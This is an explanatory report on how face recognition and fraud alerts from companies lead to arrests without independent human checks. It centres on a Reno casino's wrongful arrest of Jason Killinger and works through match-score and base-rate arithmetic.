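# How company AI alerts lead to arrest and prosecution without an independent human check

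## How a company's alert reaches the police and the courts

Many companies run software that screens people, payments or files for signs of crime. A casino may compare the faces of people walking in with photographs of people it has barred. Banks score transactions for fraud, online platforms compare uploaded images with lists of known child abuse material, and some schools and venues buy camera systems that scan for guns. Often the company handles the alert itself, for example when a guard asks somebody to leave or a bank freezes a card. Sometimes the company tells the police, and the software's output starts a criminal case.

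The process starts with an alert, or flag, which is an automated output that marks a person, file, account or event as meeting a company's criterion for suspicion, for instance that a face belongs to somebody on the barred list. If the face belongs to somebody else, the alert is a false positive. A handoff is the step at which the alert, or a statement based on it, passes from the company to police, a prosecutor or a court. The handoff can lead to state coercion, meaning the use of state power against a person through a stop, search, arrest, detention, charge or conviction. A false positive can get an innocent customer turned away from a shop, or jailed if the police act on it.

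An alert is supposed to be investigated before it leads to coercion. Until then, it is at most a lead, which justifies looking further but not coercion. The US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance treats face matches this way in its template for police policies on face recognition, which Biometric Update's *Nevada facial recognition project draws scrutiny over privacy, police oversight* summarises. Under the template, search results are advisory and do not positively identify anyone. Without further investigation, they also do not establish probable cause, the US constitutional standard for an arrest or a warrant.

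### Who runs the software, and why companies report

In the central arrangement, a company both generates the alert and reports it. In her *Complaint* for Jason Killinger, the lawyer Terri Keyser-Cooper (2026) alleges that a casino in Reno, Nevada, did this in September 2023, when it phoned police and said its face recognition software had identified a man the casino had barred.

Police can also take a company's footage and search it with a vendor's software. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Ohio, a civil rights organisation, police investigating a February 2024 homicide in Cleveland obtained video from a nearby convenience store. They passed it to the state's intelligence group for police, which used Clearview AI's face search engine to look for a match. The store supplied the video but did not accuse anyone. Cases in which a government agency runs its own scoring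 system are outside the subject of this report because no company hands anything over. For example, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to flag benefit claimants for fraud.

Companies report theft and fraud because these cost them money, and a business that has barred someone for stealing wants to keep that person out. They report gun warnings because everyone in the building could be in danger. US law also requires some companies to report. Online platforms must report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, and banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury.

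Company reports can do a lot of good. A bank whose cameras have filmed a stranger emptying a customer's account may have no other way to identify the thief, and on a private messaging service the platform may be the only one able to notice an abusive image. Police searches give a rough idea of how often face matches lead to arrests and convictions. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, cites a Washington Post investigation which found that Miami police ran 2,500 face searches between 2020 and 2024, leading to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions. However, a wrong report mostly harms the person it named rather than the company, which benefits from every correct report it makes.

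### The chain, link by link

Software first turns data, such as a camera image, a payment record or an uploaded file, into a score. Robert Dillon's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) describes the steps for faces. Dillon, a Florida crabber, is suing over his arrest for a crime in a city he says he had never visited. A complaint is one side's account, but this one's description of the technology is standard. The software finds the face in the image, may resize or enhance it, and reduces it to a numerical template. It then compares that template with each stored one and computes a similarity score for each pair. The score measures how similar the two templates are, not the probability that they come from the same person.

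The threshold is the score above which the software raises an alert. Someone at the vendor or the company has to choose it. A lower threshold flags more of the people the company is looking for, but also more people who merely resemble them. Police searches often produce a list of candidates instead of a single alert. According to Dillon's complaint, these lists contain dozens or even hundreds of faces. At most one of those faces belongs to the wanted person, and none does if that person is not in the database.

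The first person to review an alert is usually a company employee, such as a guard, fraud analyst or content reviewer, though some platforms send reports that no employee has looked at. This employee has more to go on than almost anyone who comes later. A guard can compare both photographs with the customer and ask for identification. The employee is supposed to decide whether the alert is right and what the company should do about it, and leave others to decide whether the customer has committed a crime.

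A company's alert reaches the police as a phone call, an email or a form, which can contain much less than the sender knew. Yu and Wessler, who work on privacy and technology at the ACLU, have traced how police got the name of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who was arrested. Around the start of 2020, somebody impersonated account holders at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. An investigator at the bank sent a camera image of the suspect to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran the image through face recognition software and sent back Williams's name and photograph. The bank investigator told police in the first county that the identification had come from "facial recognition software", but not who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties learned only that somebody had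 "recognized" the suspect as Williams, a suspect in the first county's investigation. These later messages didn't mention the software, or that the first county's investigation had relied on it.

The officer who receives such a report must decide whether to investigate, stop somebody, make an arrest on the spot or ask for a warrant. At this stage, the officer should either find evidence to support the lead or drop it. Garvie (2023), writing for defence lawyers, observes that a face match is often a lead in name only and in many cases has been the main or only evidence of identity. Before New Jersey police arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019, the detective's one further step was to compare the suspect's photograph with Parks's mugshot by eye. The Maryland detectives also compared photographs. By Yu and Wessler's account, they did not try to find out whether Williams could have been in Maryland on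 the dates in question, although her location-tagged social media posts put her in Oklahoma.

A supervisor reads what the officer has written and should ask whether the evidence supports it, but how thorough this review is depends on the department. Dillon's complaint alleges that the Jacksonville Beach police's only written policy on face recognition described results as "strictly investigative leads" but set no rules on supervisory review before a warrant application, what other evidence an officer needed, or what the officer had to disclose to a judge.

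Prosecutors work from the police file. They decide whether to bring a charge and whether to continue with it, based on whether the evidence could prove guilt at trial. In some places a prosecutor reads a warrant application before a judge does, while in others the police go directly to the judge. In several of the known cases, prosecutors ended the case, but late. For example, they dropped the charges against Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina man whom the Jacksonville sheriff's office had linked to a car theft through a face search, after he had spent nearly three months in jail.

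A magistrate, the judge who rules on warrants, normally sees neither the alert nor the employee who passed it on. The magistrate reads an affidavit, the officer's sworn statement, and decides from that statement alone whether there is probable cause. Dillon alleges that the affidavit against him omitted the poor quality of the image and a search of licence plate records that found no sign of his vehicles in the county around the date of the crime. It also did not address the fact that Dillon lived more than 300 miles from the restaurant where, according to a witness, the suspect was a regular. In the Cleveland homicide case, the affidavit for a search warrant did not mention face recognition, according to NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a brief that the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers filed with the ACLU and others in support of the defendant. The brief adds that the detective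 had been warned that the match was only a lead. When an officer arrests somebody on the spot, as in Reno, no magistrate reviews the case until the person is in custody.

The last stage is the trial, where a judge rules on which evidence to admit, and a judge or jury decides whether the prosecution has proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The defence can finally question the software here, if it knows that software was used. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that Francisco Arteaga, a robbery defendant, had a right to learn how the system that had matched his face worked, what its error rate was and how its operators managed the database. Biometric Update reported that the prosecution appealed that ruling to the state's supreme court. Few cases reach trial, because most American prosecutions end in a guilty plea or a dismissal.

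### The known wrongful arrests

The ACLU counts people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after relying on a false face match. It knew of at least seven in 2024. Yu and Wessler listed fourteen in April 2026, and the count had reached fifteen by June, according to the ACLU's announcement of Dillon's lawsuit, *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026). The fifteenth appears to be Richardson, whose case had become public the week before. The table combines Yu and Wessler's list with the dates in Dillon's complaint. A dash marks a date missing from both documents.

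| Person | Police force behind the arrest | Arrest | First public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey | Feb 2019 | Dec 2020 |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit | Jul 2019 | Jul 2020 |
| Robert Williams | Detroit | Jan 2020 | Jun 2020 |
| Kimberlee Williams | Three Maryland counties | Jun 2021 | Apr 2026 |
| Christopher Gatlin | St. Louis | Aug 2021 | Jan 2025 |
| Alonzo Sawyer | Maryland transit police | Mar 2022 | Feb 2023 |
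| Randal Quran Reid | Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | Nov 2022 | Jan 2023 |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit | Feb 2023 | Aug 2023 |
| Jason Killinger | Reno, Nevada | Sep 2023 | – |
| Robert Dillon | Jacksonville Beach, Florida | Aug 2024 | – |
| Javier Lorenzano-Nunez | Phoenix | Oct 2024 | Jan 2026 |
| Trevis Williams | New York City | Apr 2025 | Aug 2025 |
| Angela Lipps | Fargo, North Dakota | Jul 2025 | Mar 2026 |
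| Beau Burgess | Orlando, Florida | Aug 2025 | Feb 2026 |
| Jalil Richardson | Jacksonville, Florida | – | Jun 2026 |

This is a tally of publicly known cases, not a survey. It includes an arrest only after a lawsuit, news story or lawyer's letter makes it public. Of the twelve cases where we know both the date of the arrest and the date it became public, half took eleven months or more to become public, and Kimberlee Williams's took almost five years. More arrests from 2025 and 2026 will probably become public.

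The table appears to omit at least one case. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud after a face match, and prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November a federal judge allowed his suit against the detective to go ahead. His name is not in the table, and Kentucky is not among the ten states where the ACLU's June announcement places known cases. The count also leaves out people whose guilt remains in dispute. Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville detectives arrested in 2015 over a fifty-dollar drug sale, has maintained that the match in his case was false, but the court denied him the records he wanted to challenge it.

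Nobody knows the true number of cases, largely because the people affected often do not know that police used face recognition. Fewer than 7% of the defendants in the Miami cases learned of it. If the affidavit does not mention it either, as in Cleveland, the judge has no reason to ask. Someone who pleads guilty or whose charges are dropped may never find out that software identified them. The fifteen known cases are a minimum, and the total number of arrests involving face recognition is unknown, so they cannot be used to calculate an error rate. They are few compared with the 186 arrests in Miami alone, but that does not show that Robert Williams's arrest was an isolated mistake, as supporters of the technology called it.

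They are even weaker evidence of how often companies' own alerts go wrong. Only Killinger's arrest clearly began with a company's alert. A bank gave the police Kimberlee Williams's name, but the match came from an unidentified member of an email list. In other cases the police or a partner agency ran the search. An employee of the Jacksonville sheriff's office ran the one that produced Dillon's name. According to *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026), Lipps says in her lawsuit that police used AI to investigate her. For several of the remaining names, the ACLU's short entries do not record who ran the search. The list also covers only face recognition, so it would not include an arrest that followed from a fraud score, a flagged file or a gun detector.

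## The Reno casino arrest, one check at a time

In the early hours of September 17, 2023, guards at the Peppermill casino in Reno handcuffed Jason Killinger, a UPS truck driver, because the casino's face recognition software had matched him to a man it had barred some months earlier for sleeping on the premises. The complaint calls that man M.E. Killinger's case then went through a police officer, a sergeant, a jail, a magistrate and a prosecutor before a detective cleared him. Any of them could have stopped it or tried to, and some had good evidence that the software was wrong.

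The officer, Richard Jager, wore a body camera that recorded much of the story. Keyser-Cooper quotes the recording at length in the original complaint, filed in July 2025, and gives the time of most quotations. These quotations are the firmest evidence in the case because they can be checked against the footage, which is online. Conrad and Hackbarth (2026) say in *AI facial-recognition lawsuit*, a podcast episode from the news site This Is Reno, that the release of the footage brought the case national attention. Keyser-Cooper's account of Jager's motives, and of events before he arrived, is one side of a lawsuit that is still going on.

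### The casino's guards

By Killinger's account, he reached the Peppermill at about 11:30 p.m., gave the dealer at a craps table his Peppermill player's card and played until about 3 a.m., when he cashed in his chips. He estimates that he had gambled there hundreds of times. He had stopped at a blackjack machine on his way out when a guard came up and said, "Hi Mike, how are you?" Killinger said he was not Mike and, when the guard asked for identification, handed over his driving licence. It was a Real ID, which Nevada issues only to people who appear in person with proof of identity such as a birth certificate or passport. The guard apologised, addressed him as Mr Killinger and backed off.

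If it happened this way, the first human check worked. A guard compared Killinger with his licence and accepted that the software had the wrong person. The guard apologised, but the alert stayed in place. Within moments, although nothing about Killinger had changed, guards surrounded him, handcuffed him and told him he was under arrest for trespassing.

The guards in the security office had more evidence available than anyone who dealt with the case later. They had Killinger, his licence, the notice barring M.E., and a copy of M.E.'s licence, and the records of Killinger's player's card were in the same building. A long playing history would have been hard to reconcile with the idea that M.E. had invented a second identity to evade a ban only months old. Keyser-Cooper alleges that the guards instead taunted Killinger and tried to make him admit that he was M.E.

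They did tell the police about the problem, however. On the recording, they explain to Jager that the man had shown a licence in the name of Killinger but looked exactly like M.E. Jager knew both where the accusation came from and the main evidence against it. In the Maryland bank case, by contrast, later investigators never learned that the name they received had come from a face search.

### The officer

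Killinger expected the police to sort out the mistake, and when Jager walked in he said, "Thank God you're here!" The recording shows Jager holding Killinger's licence within a minute, and he soon had M.E.'s to compare it with. Keyser-Cooper concedes that the faces are similar. The table gives the main differences she lists between the two men. M.E.'s height comes from *Wrongly Arrested Peppermill Casino Guest Seeks Names of 168 Others* (Conneller, 2026), which describes him as the shorter of the two.

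| | Killinger | M.E. |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 6 ft 1 in | Shorter |
| Weight | 285 lb | 50 lb less |
| Birth year | 1983 | Five years earlier (seven in the amended complaint) |
| Eyes | Blue | Hazel |
| Licence class | A (commercial) | C |
| Endorsements | Several, including tankers, school buses and double or triple trailers | None |

The signatures and addresses were also different. Some of these differences are weak evidence, because people gain weight and somebody with a false licence would naturally put a different birth date and address on it. The difference in height is harder to explain, because adults cannot change their height and Killinger was there to be measured.

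Jager looked from one document to the other and called the situation "super weird". He reasoned aloud that, since the software had found a match, the man had given a false identity either when the casino barred M.E. or that night. Both explanations assumed that the man and M.E. were the same person.

He then went outside and asked for a records check on each licence, which was a sensible step. Both licences were valid and neither man had ever been arrested, as one would expect if they were two different people. That should have ended the matter, but Jager kept to his theory and changed the explanation. Minutes after the second result, he was still saying that the man was "somehow making some fake identification". Soon afterwards, he told his supervisor he had "a feeling" that Killinger had "a hookup with the DMV", meaning that a corrupt official at the state's motor vehicle department had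 registered two licences for him under different names.

In the same call, Jager considered the correct explanation, that Killinger was who he said he was and had never been barred, but he doubted it "because their software is pretty cool". Another reason he gave was that Killinger was acting suspiciously. His comment about the software is a clear example of what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output instead of weighing the evidence oneself.

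Jager's fullest defence of the arrest is also on the recording, and Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability* quotes it. He told Killinger that he could "legitimately" have a doppelgänger, but that a "reasonable and prudent person" would look at the software, the pictures and Killinger's own licence photograph and conclude that they all showed one man with two identities. This is close to the legal language of probable cause, but everything Jager listed is the same piece of evidence, that Killinger's face looks like M.E.'s. If two men look alike enough to confuse the software, an officer comparing their photographs may well be confused too.

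Killinger had evidence of his identity close by that did not depend on his face. He had a debit card and the player's card in his pocket. In his car outside were the vehicle's registration and insurance card, a UPS pay stub, a medical card for commercial drivers and a union card, all in his name. Keyser-Cooper alleges that Jager never asked what other identification he had, refused to look at it and ignored what Killinger told him. This fits the quoted parts of the recording, in which Killinger says he drives for UPS and Jager does not follow up.

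### The sergeant on the telephone

About 23 minutes after meeting Killinger, Jager called his sergeant. He said that the Peppermill had "pretty sophisticated artificial intelligence software" and that it had found a "100% match". He added that Killinger had shown identification in a different name, that M.E.'s licence was valid, and that the photographs looked like the same man. The sergeant replied that they were "going to have to arrest this guy" and run his fingerprints.

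The sergeant could not see either licence or speak to Killinger, and he got his information from an officer who already believed the match. But Jager's summary contained the contradiction, and asking how tall each man was, or what else Killinger had in his wallet, might have changed the outcome. By Keyser-Cooper's account, the sergeant did not ask about other identification. She also accuses Jager of falsely telling him, as a fact, that Killinger had a contact at the DMV. But in the quotation, Jager presented the idea as a feeling, after the sergeant had already proposed the arrest.

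The two of them were using an arrest to find out who the man was, but the case against him depended entirely on his identity. Walking through a casino is legal unless the casino has barred you, so if he was Killinger, he had not trespassed. Jager partly recognized this. He told the sergeant that he would book the man only for trespass and leave out "O & R", apparently obstructing and resisting, "just in case he is the name he presented". But the trespass charge also depended on whether the man had given his real name.

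### The written match and the citizen's arrest

Jager did two things at the casino that made the mistake harder to undo. One was asking the casino to write the "100% match" into its complaint. He may simply have wanted the paperwork to be complete. But the guards had only told him about the software's result, and now prosecutors would receive it as a written statement from the business that had reported the crime. Anyone who read that statement beside Jager's own report would see two documents that agreed, one from a casino and one from a police officer, although both relied on the same comparison of faces.

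Sources also disagree about the number. Jager says 100% on the recording, while CDLLife's *Trucker wrongly detained through casino's AI identification software now suing officer*, relying on This Is Reno, gives 99.9%. The difference matters little, because neither figure is the probability that the two faces belong to one person. A reader who did not know that would probably take "100%" to mean there was no doubt.

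The other was his handling of the citizen's arrest. The guards had arrested Killinger as private citizens before any police officer came. Jager believed this obliged him to take Killinger to jail. "Our hands are tied," he says on the recording. If he was right, the casino had made the decision, and his own doubts did not matter.

Nevada law gives this belief some support. It requires an officer who receives a prisoner from a private citizen to take the prisoner before a magistrate. But for a misdemeanour, the officer may write a citation instead if the prisoner gives satisfactory evidence of identity and seems likely to come to court. A citizen's arrest also does not replace the officer's own judgement about probable cause. Jager therefore had at least two other options, releasing Killinger or citing him.

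According to Keyser-Cooper, Jager said that he would have written a citation if he had known who Killinger was, or if Killinger had admitted to being M.E. M.E. could have signed a form and gone home. Because Killinger truthfully denied being M.E., and the match had persuaded Jager not to trust his valid licence, Jager booked him as "John Doe".

### From the jail to the detective

Jager expected the jail to settle the question, and it did. The fingerprint search might have found nothing, since neither man had an arrest record, but it identified him as Killinger, and the jail's papers were changed from "John Doe" to his real name. Accounts of how long he was held range from about four hours (Conrad and Hackbarth) to half a day (Our Town Reno).

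This was the best evidence anyone had obtained, and it didn't depend on his face. Yet the trespass case continued under the corrected name, even though, as Keyser-Cooper points out, nobody named Killinger had ever been barred from the Peppermill. The jail had established who he was, but someone else had to decide what that meant for the charge.

A magistrate found probable cause the next day. Magistrates normally make that decision from the officer's written account alone. Keyser-Cooper alleges that Jager's arrest documents falsely stated that Killinger had produced "conflicting" identification and had "no documentation" to show who he was.

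Jager's statement about documentation is much harder to defend than his statement about conflicting licences, because he had held Killinger's licence and a records check had shown that it was valid. Killinger produced only one licence, and the other was the casino's copy of M.E.'s, but an officer who sincerely believed the two men were the same person might describe the licences as conflicting. Jager's remarks on the recording suggest that he did believe this, at least some of the time. A magistrate who believed both of his statements would have thought that Killinger had two identities and could prove neither.

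After the fingerprint result, the prosecutor referred Killinger for identity theft instead of dropping the matter. The referral follows from Jager's theory. Although fingerprints could prove that the man in the jail was Killinger, they could not rule out that he had previously passed himself off as M.E., which would have meant using a real person's identity. So the evidence that should have cleared Killinger of trespass could be read as pointing to a more serious crime, even though the only support for that crime was still the resemblance. One way to test this was to find M.E., whose address was on his licence, and establish that there were two men.

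A detective finally cleared Killinger, and the trespass charge was dismissed, but by then Killinger had an arrest record for the first time. After the referral, the detective's job was to investigate who had done what. Everyone before the detective had decided narrower questions, such as whether to hold Killinger, how to book him or whether the papers were sufficient.

### The lawsuit

Killinger sued the casino separately, and the Peppermill settled for an undisclosed sum. Because of the settlement, no court ruled on whether its guards acted lawfully or why they continued after one of them had apologised.

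The officer's deposition in the case against Jager was in the court file by February 2026. Conrad and Hackbarth report that he apologised to Killinger and acknowledged that he had received no training on face recognition and arrests. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that he also described a custom of accepting matches from reputable businesses. By his account, in the deposition and on the recording, he found the resemblance striking, knew of no reason to distrust the casino's software, and did what officers in Reno normally did.

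News reports have left some confusion about whether a court has cleared Jager. In late March 2026, federal judge Miranda Du ruled that he had qualified immunity for the arrest. Qualified immunity shields officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law, so the ruling does not show that the arrest was right. Our Town Reno reported the following week that he still faces claims of excessive force, malicious prosecution and fabrication of evidence. The last two concern what he wrote and its consequences, so the alleged falsehoods in the arrest papers now matter more to his own position than the decision to arrest.

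The same ruling let Killinger add the City of Reno as a defendant. A city cannot claim qualified immunity, but it is liable only for its own policies, customs or failures, not simply because it employs the officer. Killinger alleges that Reno had no adequate policy on face recognition and did not train its officers, although they regularly relied on matches from private businesses. The lack of training and the custom that Jager described in his testimony make him look less to blame, but they are also what Killinger needs to prove against the city.

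The parties dispute how regular this reliance was. The lawsuit alleges thousands of unlawful arrests. The firmest number so far is 168, which counts only the people Reno police cited or took away after the Peppermill's software had identified them. In August 2026 Killinger asked the court to make the city hand over their names so he could look for other mistakes. The city objected on privacy grounds and argued that only 16 of the incidents came before his arrest, Conneller reports. The timing argument is legally reasonable, because a custom has to exist before it can cause an arrest. But it also means that about 150 of the incidents, nine in ten, came after police had jailed the wrong man on a Peppermill match. Most of the 168 may well have been people the casino had barred, but Killinger cannot check without their names.

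The city has otherwise said little in public about the case. In court, its attorney's office accused Keyser-Cooper of improperly sharing case details with This Is Reno and wanted the state bar to investigate her. The accusation also concerned Conrad, who says his reporting came from public court filings. The office later corrected part of its statement.

In September 2025, two years after Killinger's arrest and less than two months after he sued, Reno police held a training session teaching that face recognition alone is not probable cause for an arrest. A year later, the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, backed his case, according to *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance* (Burt, 2026). The claims against the city and the remaining claims against Jager were still open in October 2026, when *Reno PD liability in facial recognition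 arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) reported that the city's liability depends on training.

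## What a match score or fraud score says about guilt

Jager told his sergeant about the "100% match" as if it proved who Killinger was. No match score can prove identity, because the chance that two similar faces belong to the same person also depends on how many of the people scanned are actually on the list. Even a correct match shows only who someone is, not whether they committed a crime.

### From two photographs to a score

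The software rotates and scales each face to a standard position. A neural network then converts the face into a template, which is a vector, or list, of typically several hundred numbers.

Training on a very large set of labelled photographs adjusts the network until two pictures of the same person produce similar vectors and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The network does not use height or weight. CDLLife reports that the Peppermill's software matched Killinger on his face alone.

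A common way to compare two vectors is to take the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers each, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products of matching entries, 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A vendor could display this as 0.96, 96 or "96%", although nobody has calculated a probability. A score of "100%" might only mean that the score reached the top of the vendor's scale or the software rounded it up.

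The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests vendors' algorithms, warns in its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) that similarity scores "cannot be understood as probabilities". Each vendor chooses its own scale, and scores can change from one version of an algorithm to the next. In *Face Recognition*, a talk on NIST's tests, Grother (2026) compares two algorithms' scores for a pair of photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from Paravision gave the pair 0.41, a strong match because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people score that high. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave it 0.56, a failed match because about one in 500 pairs of different people score that high.

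These frequencies are false match rates. They are much more informative than the raw score, but like the raw score, they are not the probability that a match is wrong. A false match rate is the chance of a high score if the two people are different, whereas an officer needs the chance that the two people are different if the score is high. Confusing the two is called the prosecutor's fallacy.

Police searches that produce a candidate list often use no threshold, so the software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, however low their scores. In other systems, the user can lower the threshold. In Grother's Clearview AI example, a search at a threshold of 45 returns nothing, and a second search at 42 returns two leads.

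### How often an alert is right

Three rates together determine the share of alerts that are right, which is called the positive predictive value. In a casino that uses software to spot banned visitors, the detection rate is the share of banned visitors the software flags, the false positive rate is the share of other visitors it flags, and the base rate is the share of all visitors who are banned.

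In a hypothetical example, a casino has 10,000 visitors a day, 2 of whom are banned. Its software flags 90% of banned visitors and 0.1% of everyone else. On an average day, it correctly flags 1.8 people and wrongly flags about 10. Only about 15% of its alerts are right, even though it clears 99.9% of visitors who aren't banned.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer. In its odds form, it is:

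odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the person is banned, divided by how probable it is if the person is not. For an alert, that is 0.9 ÷ 0.001 = 900. The odds that a random visitor is banned are 2 to 9,998, or about 1 to 5,000. Multiplying by 900 gives odds of about 0.18 to 1, a probability of about 15%. The alert is strong evidence, but so few visitors are banned that a flagged visitor is still probably not one of them.

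Now suppose the person shows a valid licence in another name. Assume 95% of innocent visitors would do this when stopped, but only 1% of banned ones could. Such a licence would then appear in 9.5 of the day's 10 false alerts and 0.018 of the 1.8 true ones, so the probability that the person is banned falls from 15% to about 0.2%. In the formula, the licence has a likelihood ratio of 0.01 ÷ 0.95, or about 1 to 95. Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the licence check is independent of the alert.

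Killinger showed a licence like this, though the Peppermill's real rates may be very different. The 1% is the least certain assumption, because some banned people carry false papers. But even if 20% of banned people could produce a valid licence in another name, the probability would be below 4%.

### Longer lists and worse pictures

The software compares each visitor with everyone on the watchlist, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. If the false match rate is f and the list has N people, the chance that an innocent visitor matches at least one of them is 1 − (1 − f)^N, or roughly N × f when N × f is small. NIST gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 cheats and a false match rate of one in a million. One innocent visitor in 2,000 sets off an alert, so 10,000 visitors a day produce 5 false alerts. NIST expects staff to investigate each alert, for example by taking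 more photographs or looking at the person's car and companions.

Lengthening the list makes alerts less reliable when the added people rarely visit, as might happen if casinos in several states pooled their lists. If the casino in NIST's example added 9,500 such people, it would have about 100 false alerts a day instead of 5, and almost no additional true ones. If the added people visit as often as those already on the list, true alerts grow as fast as false ones, and the alerts stay as reliable as before.

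*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews several studies and concludes that larger databases produce closer lookalikes. In one of those studies, by Pangelinan and colleagues, the scores of wrong matches rose as the database grew, while those of right matches stayed about the same. However, according to NIST, some algorithms adjust their scores to the database and keep the false positive rate roughly constant. With such an algorithm, the score for the same two photographs can depend on who else is in the database.

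Poor images mainly cause misses, because a blurred picture of a banned person may no longer resemble the one on file. They can also cause false matches, because a very small image has little detail to distinguish one person from another. Grother shows a face image of 32 by 24 pixels that gets a high score against a picture of somebody else. Both kinds of error increase as the head turns away from the camera. If bad images raised the false positive rate in the illustrative casino to 1% and cut detection to 60%, only about 1% of its alerts would be right.

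### What the accuracy tests measure

The best algorithms have very low error rates in NIST's tests of one-to-many search, in which software compares one face with a whole database. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that in the July 2024 results, an algorithm from NEC missed 0.15% of the people in the database, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

Averages like these hide large differences between groups. NIST searched a database of about 350,000 people from four regions of the world. With one algorithm at a single threshold, 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women who were not in the database returned a false match, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men. This 80-fold gap is partly because the database held more than five times as many East Asian women, which gave the software more chances to confuse them. After dividing each rate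 by the number of people from that group in the database, the gap is still about 15-fold. If a casino's false positive rate were 15 times higher for one group, and people in that group were no more likely to be banned, the share of alerts for them that were correct would fall from 15% to about 1%.

NIST generally finds more false positives among women, people of African or Asian origin, the old and the very young. One algorithm produced about 200 times as many false positives for East Asian women as for European women, while another kept every group within three times the European women's rate. NIST attributes the differences to training data that lacks diversity and to developers not training their algorithms to equalise false positive rates. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces.

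A shop or casino may not get the accuracy that NIST measures. The search images in NIST's demographic test were like visa photographs: an attendant took them with a dedicated camera, in good light, and the subjects faced forward without glasses. A ceiling camera films people who are moving, looking down or wearing hats. Clare Garvie writes in her article for NACDL that police have run searches with worse and more heavily edited photographs than the tests cover.

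The threshold may also be wrong for the place where the system is used. Businesses often use the one their vendor recommends, which the vendor may have chosen in trials on a different population. NIST therefore advises testing the system where it will operate and setting the threshold for the group with the most false positives. NIST also says that gaps in false positives between groups appear even with good photographs, so bad photographs do not fully explain them. Poor images widen the gaps with some algorithms and narrow them with others.

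The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, found that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's face recognition system had generated thousands of false matches. In December 2023, it barred the company from using the technology for five years. Regulators noted higher false positive rates in shops that served mainly Black and Asian communities, according to *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists.

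### When high accuracy is enough

Vendors reply that face recognition is now very accurate, and NIST's tests support them. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in searches of 12 million mugshots and had cut errors in matching visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. Grother added his own 2004 portrait to a database of 12 million other people, and ten algorithms found it from later pictures, including one in full profile. He says that, apart from special cases such as twins, a face search will succeed every time if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the photographs are reasonably good, unaltered and not too far apart in time, and the person is in the database. The last condition usually isn't met when the software wrongly matches somebody like Killinger to a person in the database, because the person wrongly matched is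 usually not in it.

The table changes one number at a time in the illustrative casino.

| Change | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 10 | 15% |
| Detection rises to NEC's 99.85% | 2.0 | 10 | 17% |
| False positives fall by 40% | 1.8 | 6 | 23% |
| False positive rate falls to 1 in 100,000 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 95% |
| 200 visitors are banned instead of 2 | 180 | 10 | 95% |

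Detecting nearly every banned visitor does little to make alerts more reliable, because almost all the errors involve people who are not banned. For most alerts to be right, the false positive rate must be below the base rate times the detection rate. Here, that means the system must wrongly flag fewer than about 1 in 5,500 visitors who are not banned. A good system can achieve this with a high threshold and a short list. However, a high threshold also misses more banned visitors, which may mean few extra misses with clear photographs but many with blurred ones. Even a high threshold may not separate identical twins.

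The vendors' argument works best where most of the people scanned are on the list, such as at an aircraft gate where software checks faces against those of passengers booked on the flight. If 99% of the people at the gate were booked, then with the casino's error rates only about one match in 90,000 would be someone who wasn't, ignoring cases where the software mistakes one passenger for another. The same software can therefore be very reliable for boarding, even if most of its matches are wrong when it looks for a few banned people in a crowd.

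### Fraud scores

The same arithmetic applies to fraud alerts, but a fraud score has a further weakness because it depends on past decisions about what counted as fraud. A developer builds a typical scoring model from old transactions with labels such as "fraud" or "legitimate", along with details like the amount, the time and the device. Training adjusts the model until it gives high scores to the transactions labelled as fraud. The score for a new transaction therefore estimates how much it resembles the transactions that were labelled as fraud.

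The labels may come from customers' complaints, investigators' decisions or account closures, and any mistakes in them carry over into the model. If a customer falsely disputes a genuine purchase, the data may record it as fraud, while a theft that nobody notices goes in as legitimate. If investigators looked harder at one kind of customer, they will have found more fraud there, and the model will flag the same kind of customer again. When a bank blocks a payment, it may never learn whether the payment was legitimate. Testing the model against labels from the same source will not reveal these problems.

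A fraud score can be closer to a probability than a face match score is. A developer can check, for instance, that about 80% of transactions scoring 0.8 are later labeled as fraud. But a raw score can greatly overstate the risk, because fraud is rare and developers often add extra cases of it to the training data. Suppose half the transactions in the training data are fraudulent, but only 1 in 1,000 are in real use. A score of 0.9 then means the odds of fraud are 9 to 1 in the training data but 9 to 999 in real use, a probability of less than 1%. Developers can correct for this, but an officer who reads "90% fraud risk" in a bank's report cannot tell whether they did.

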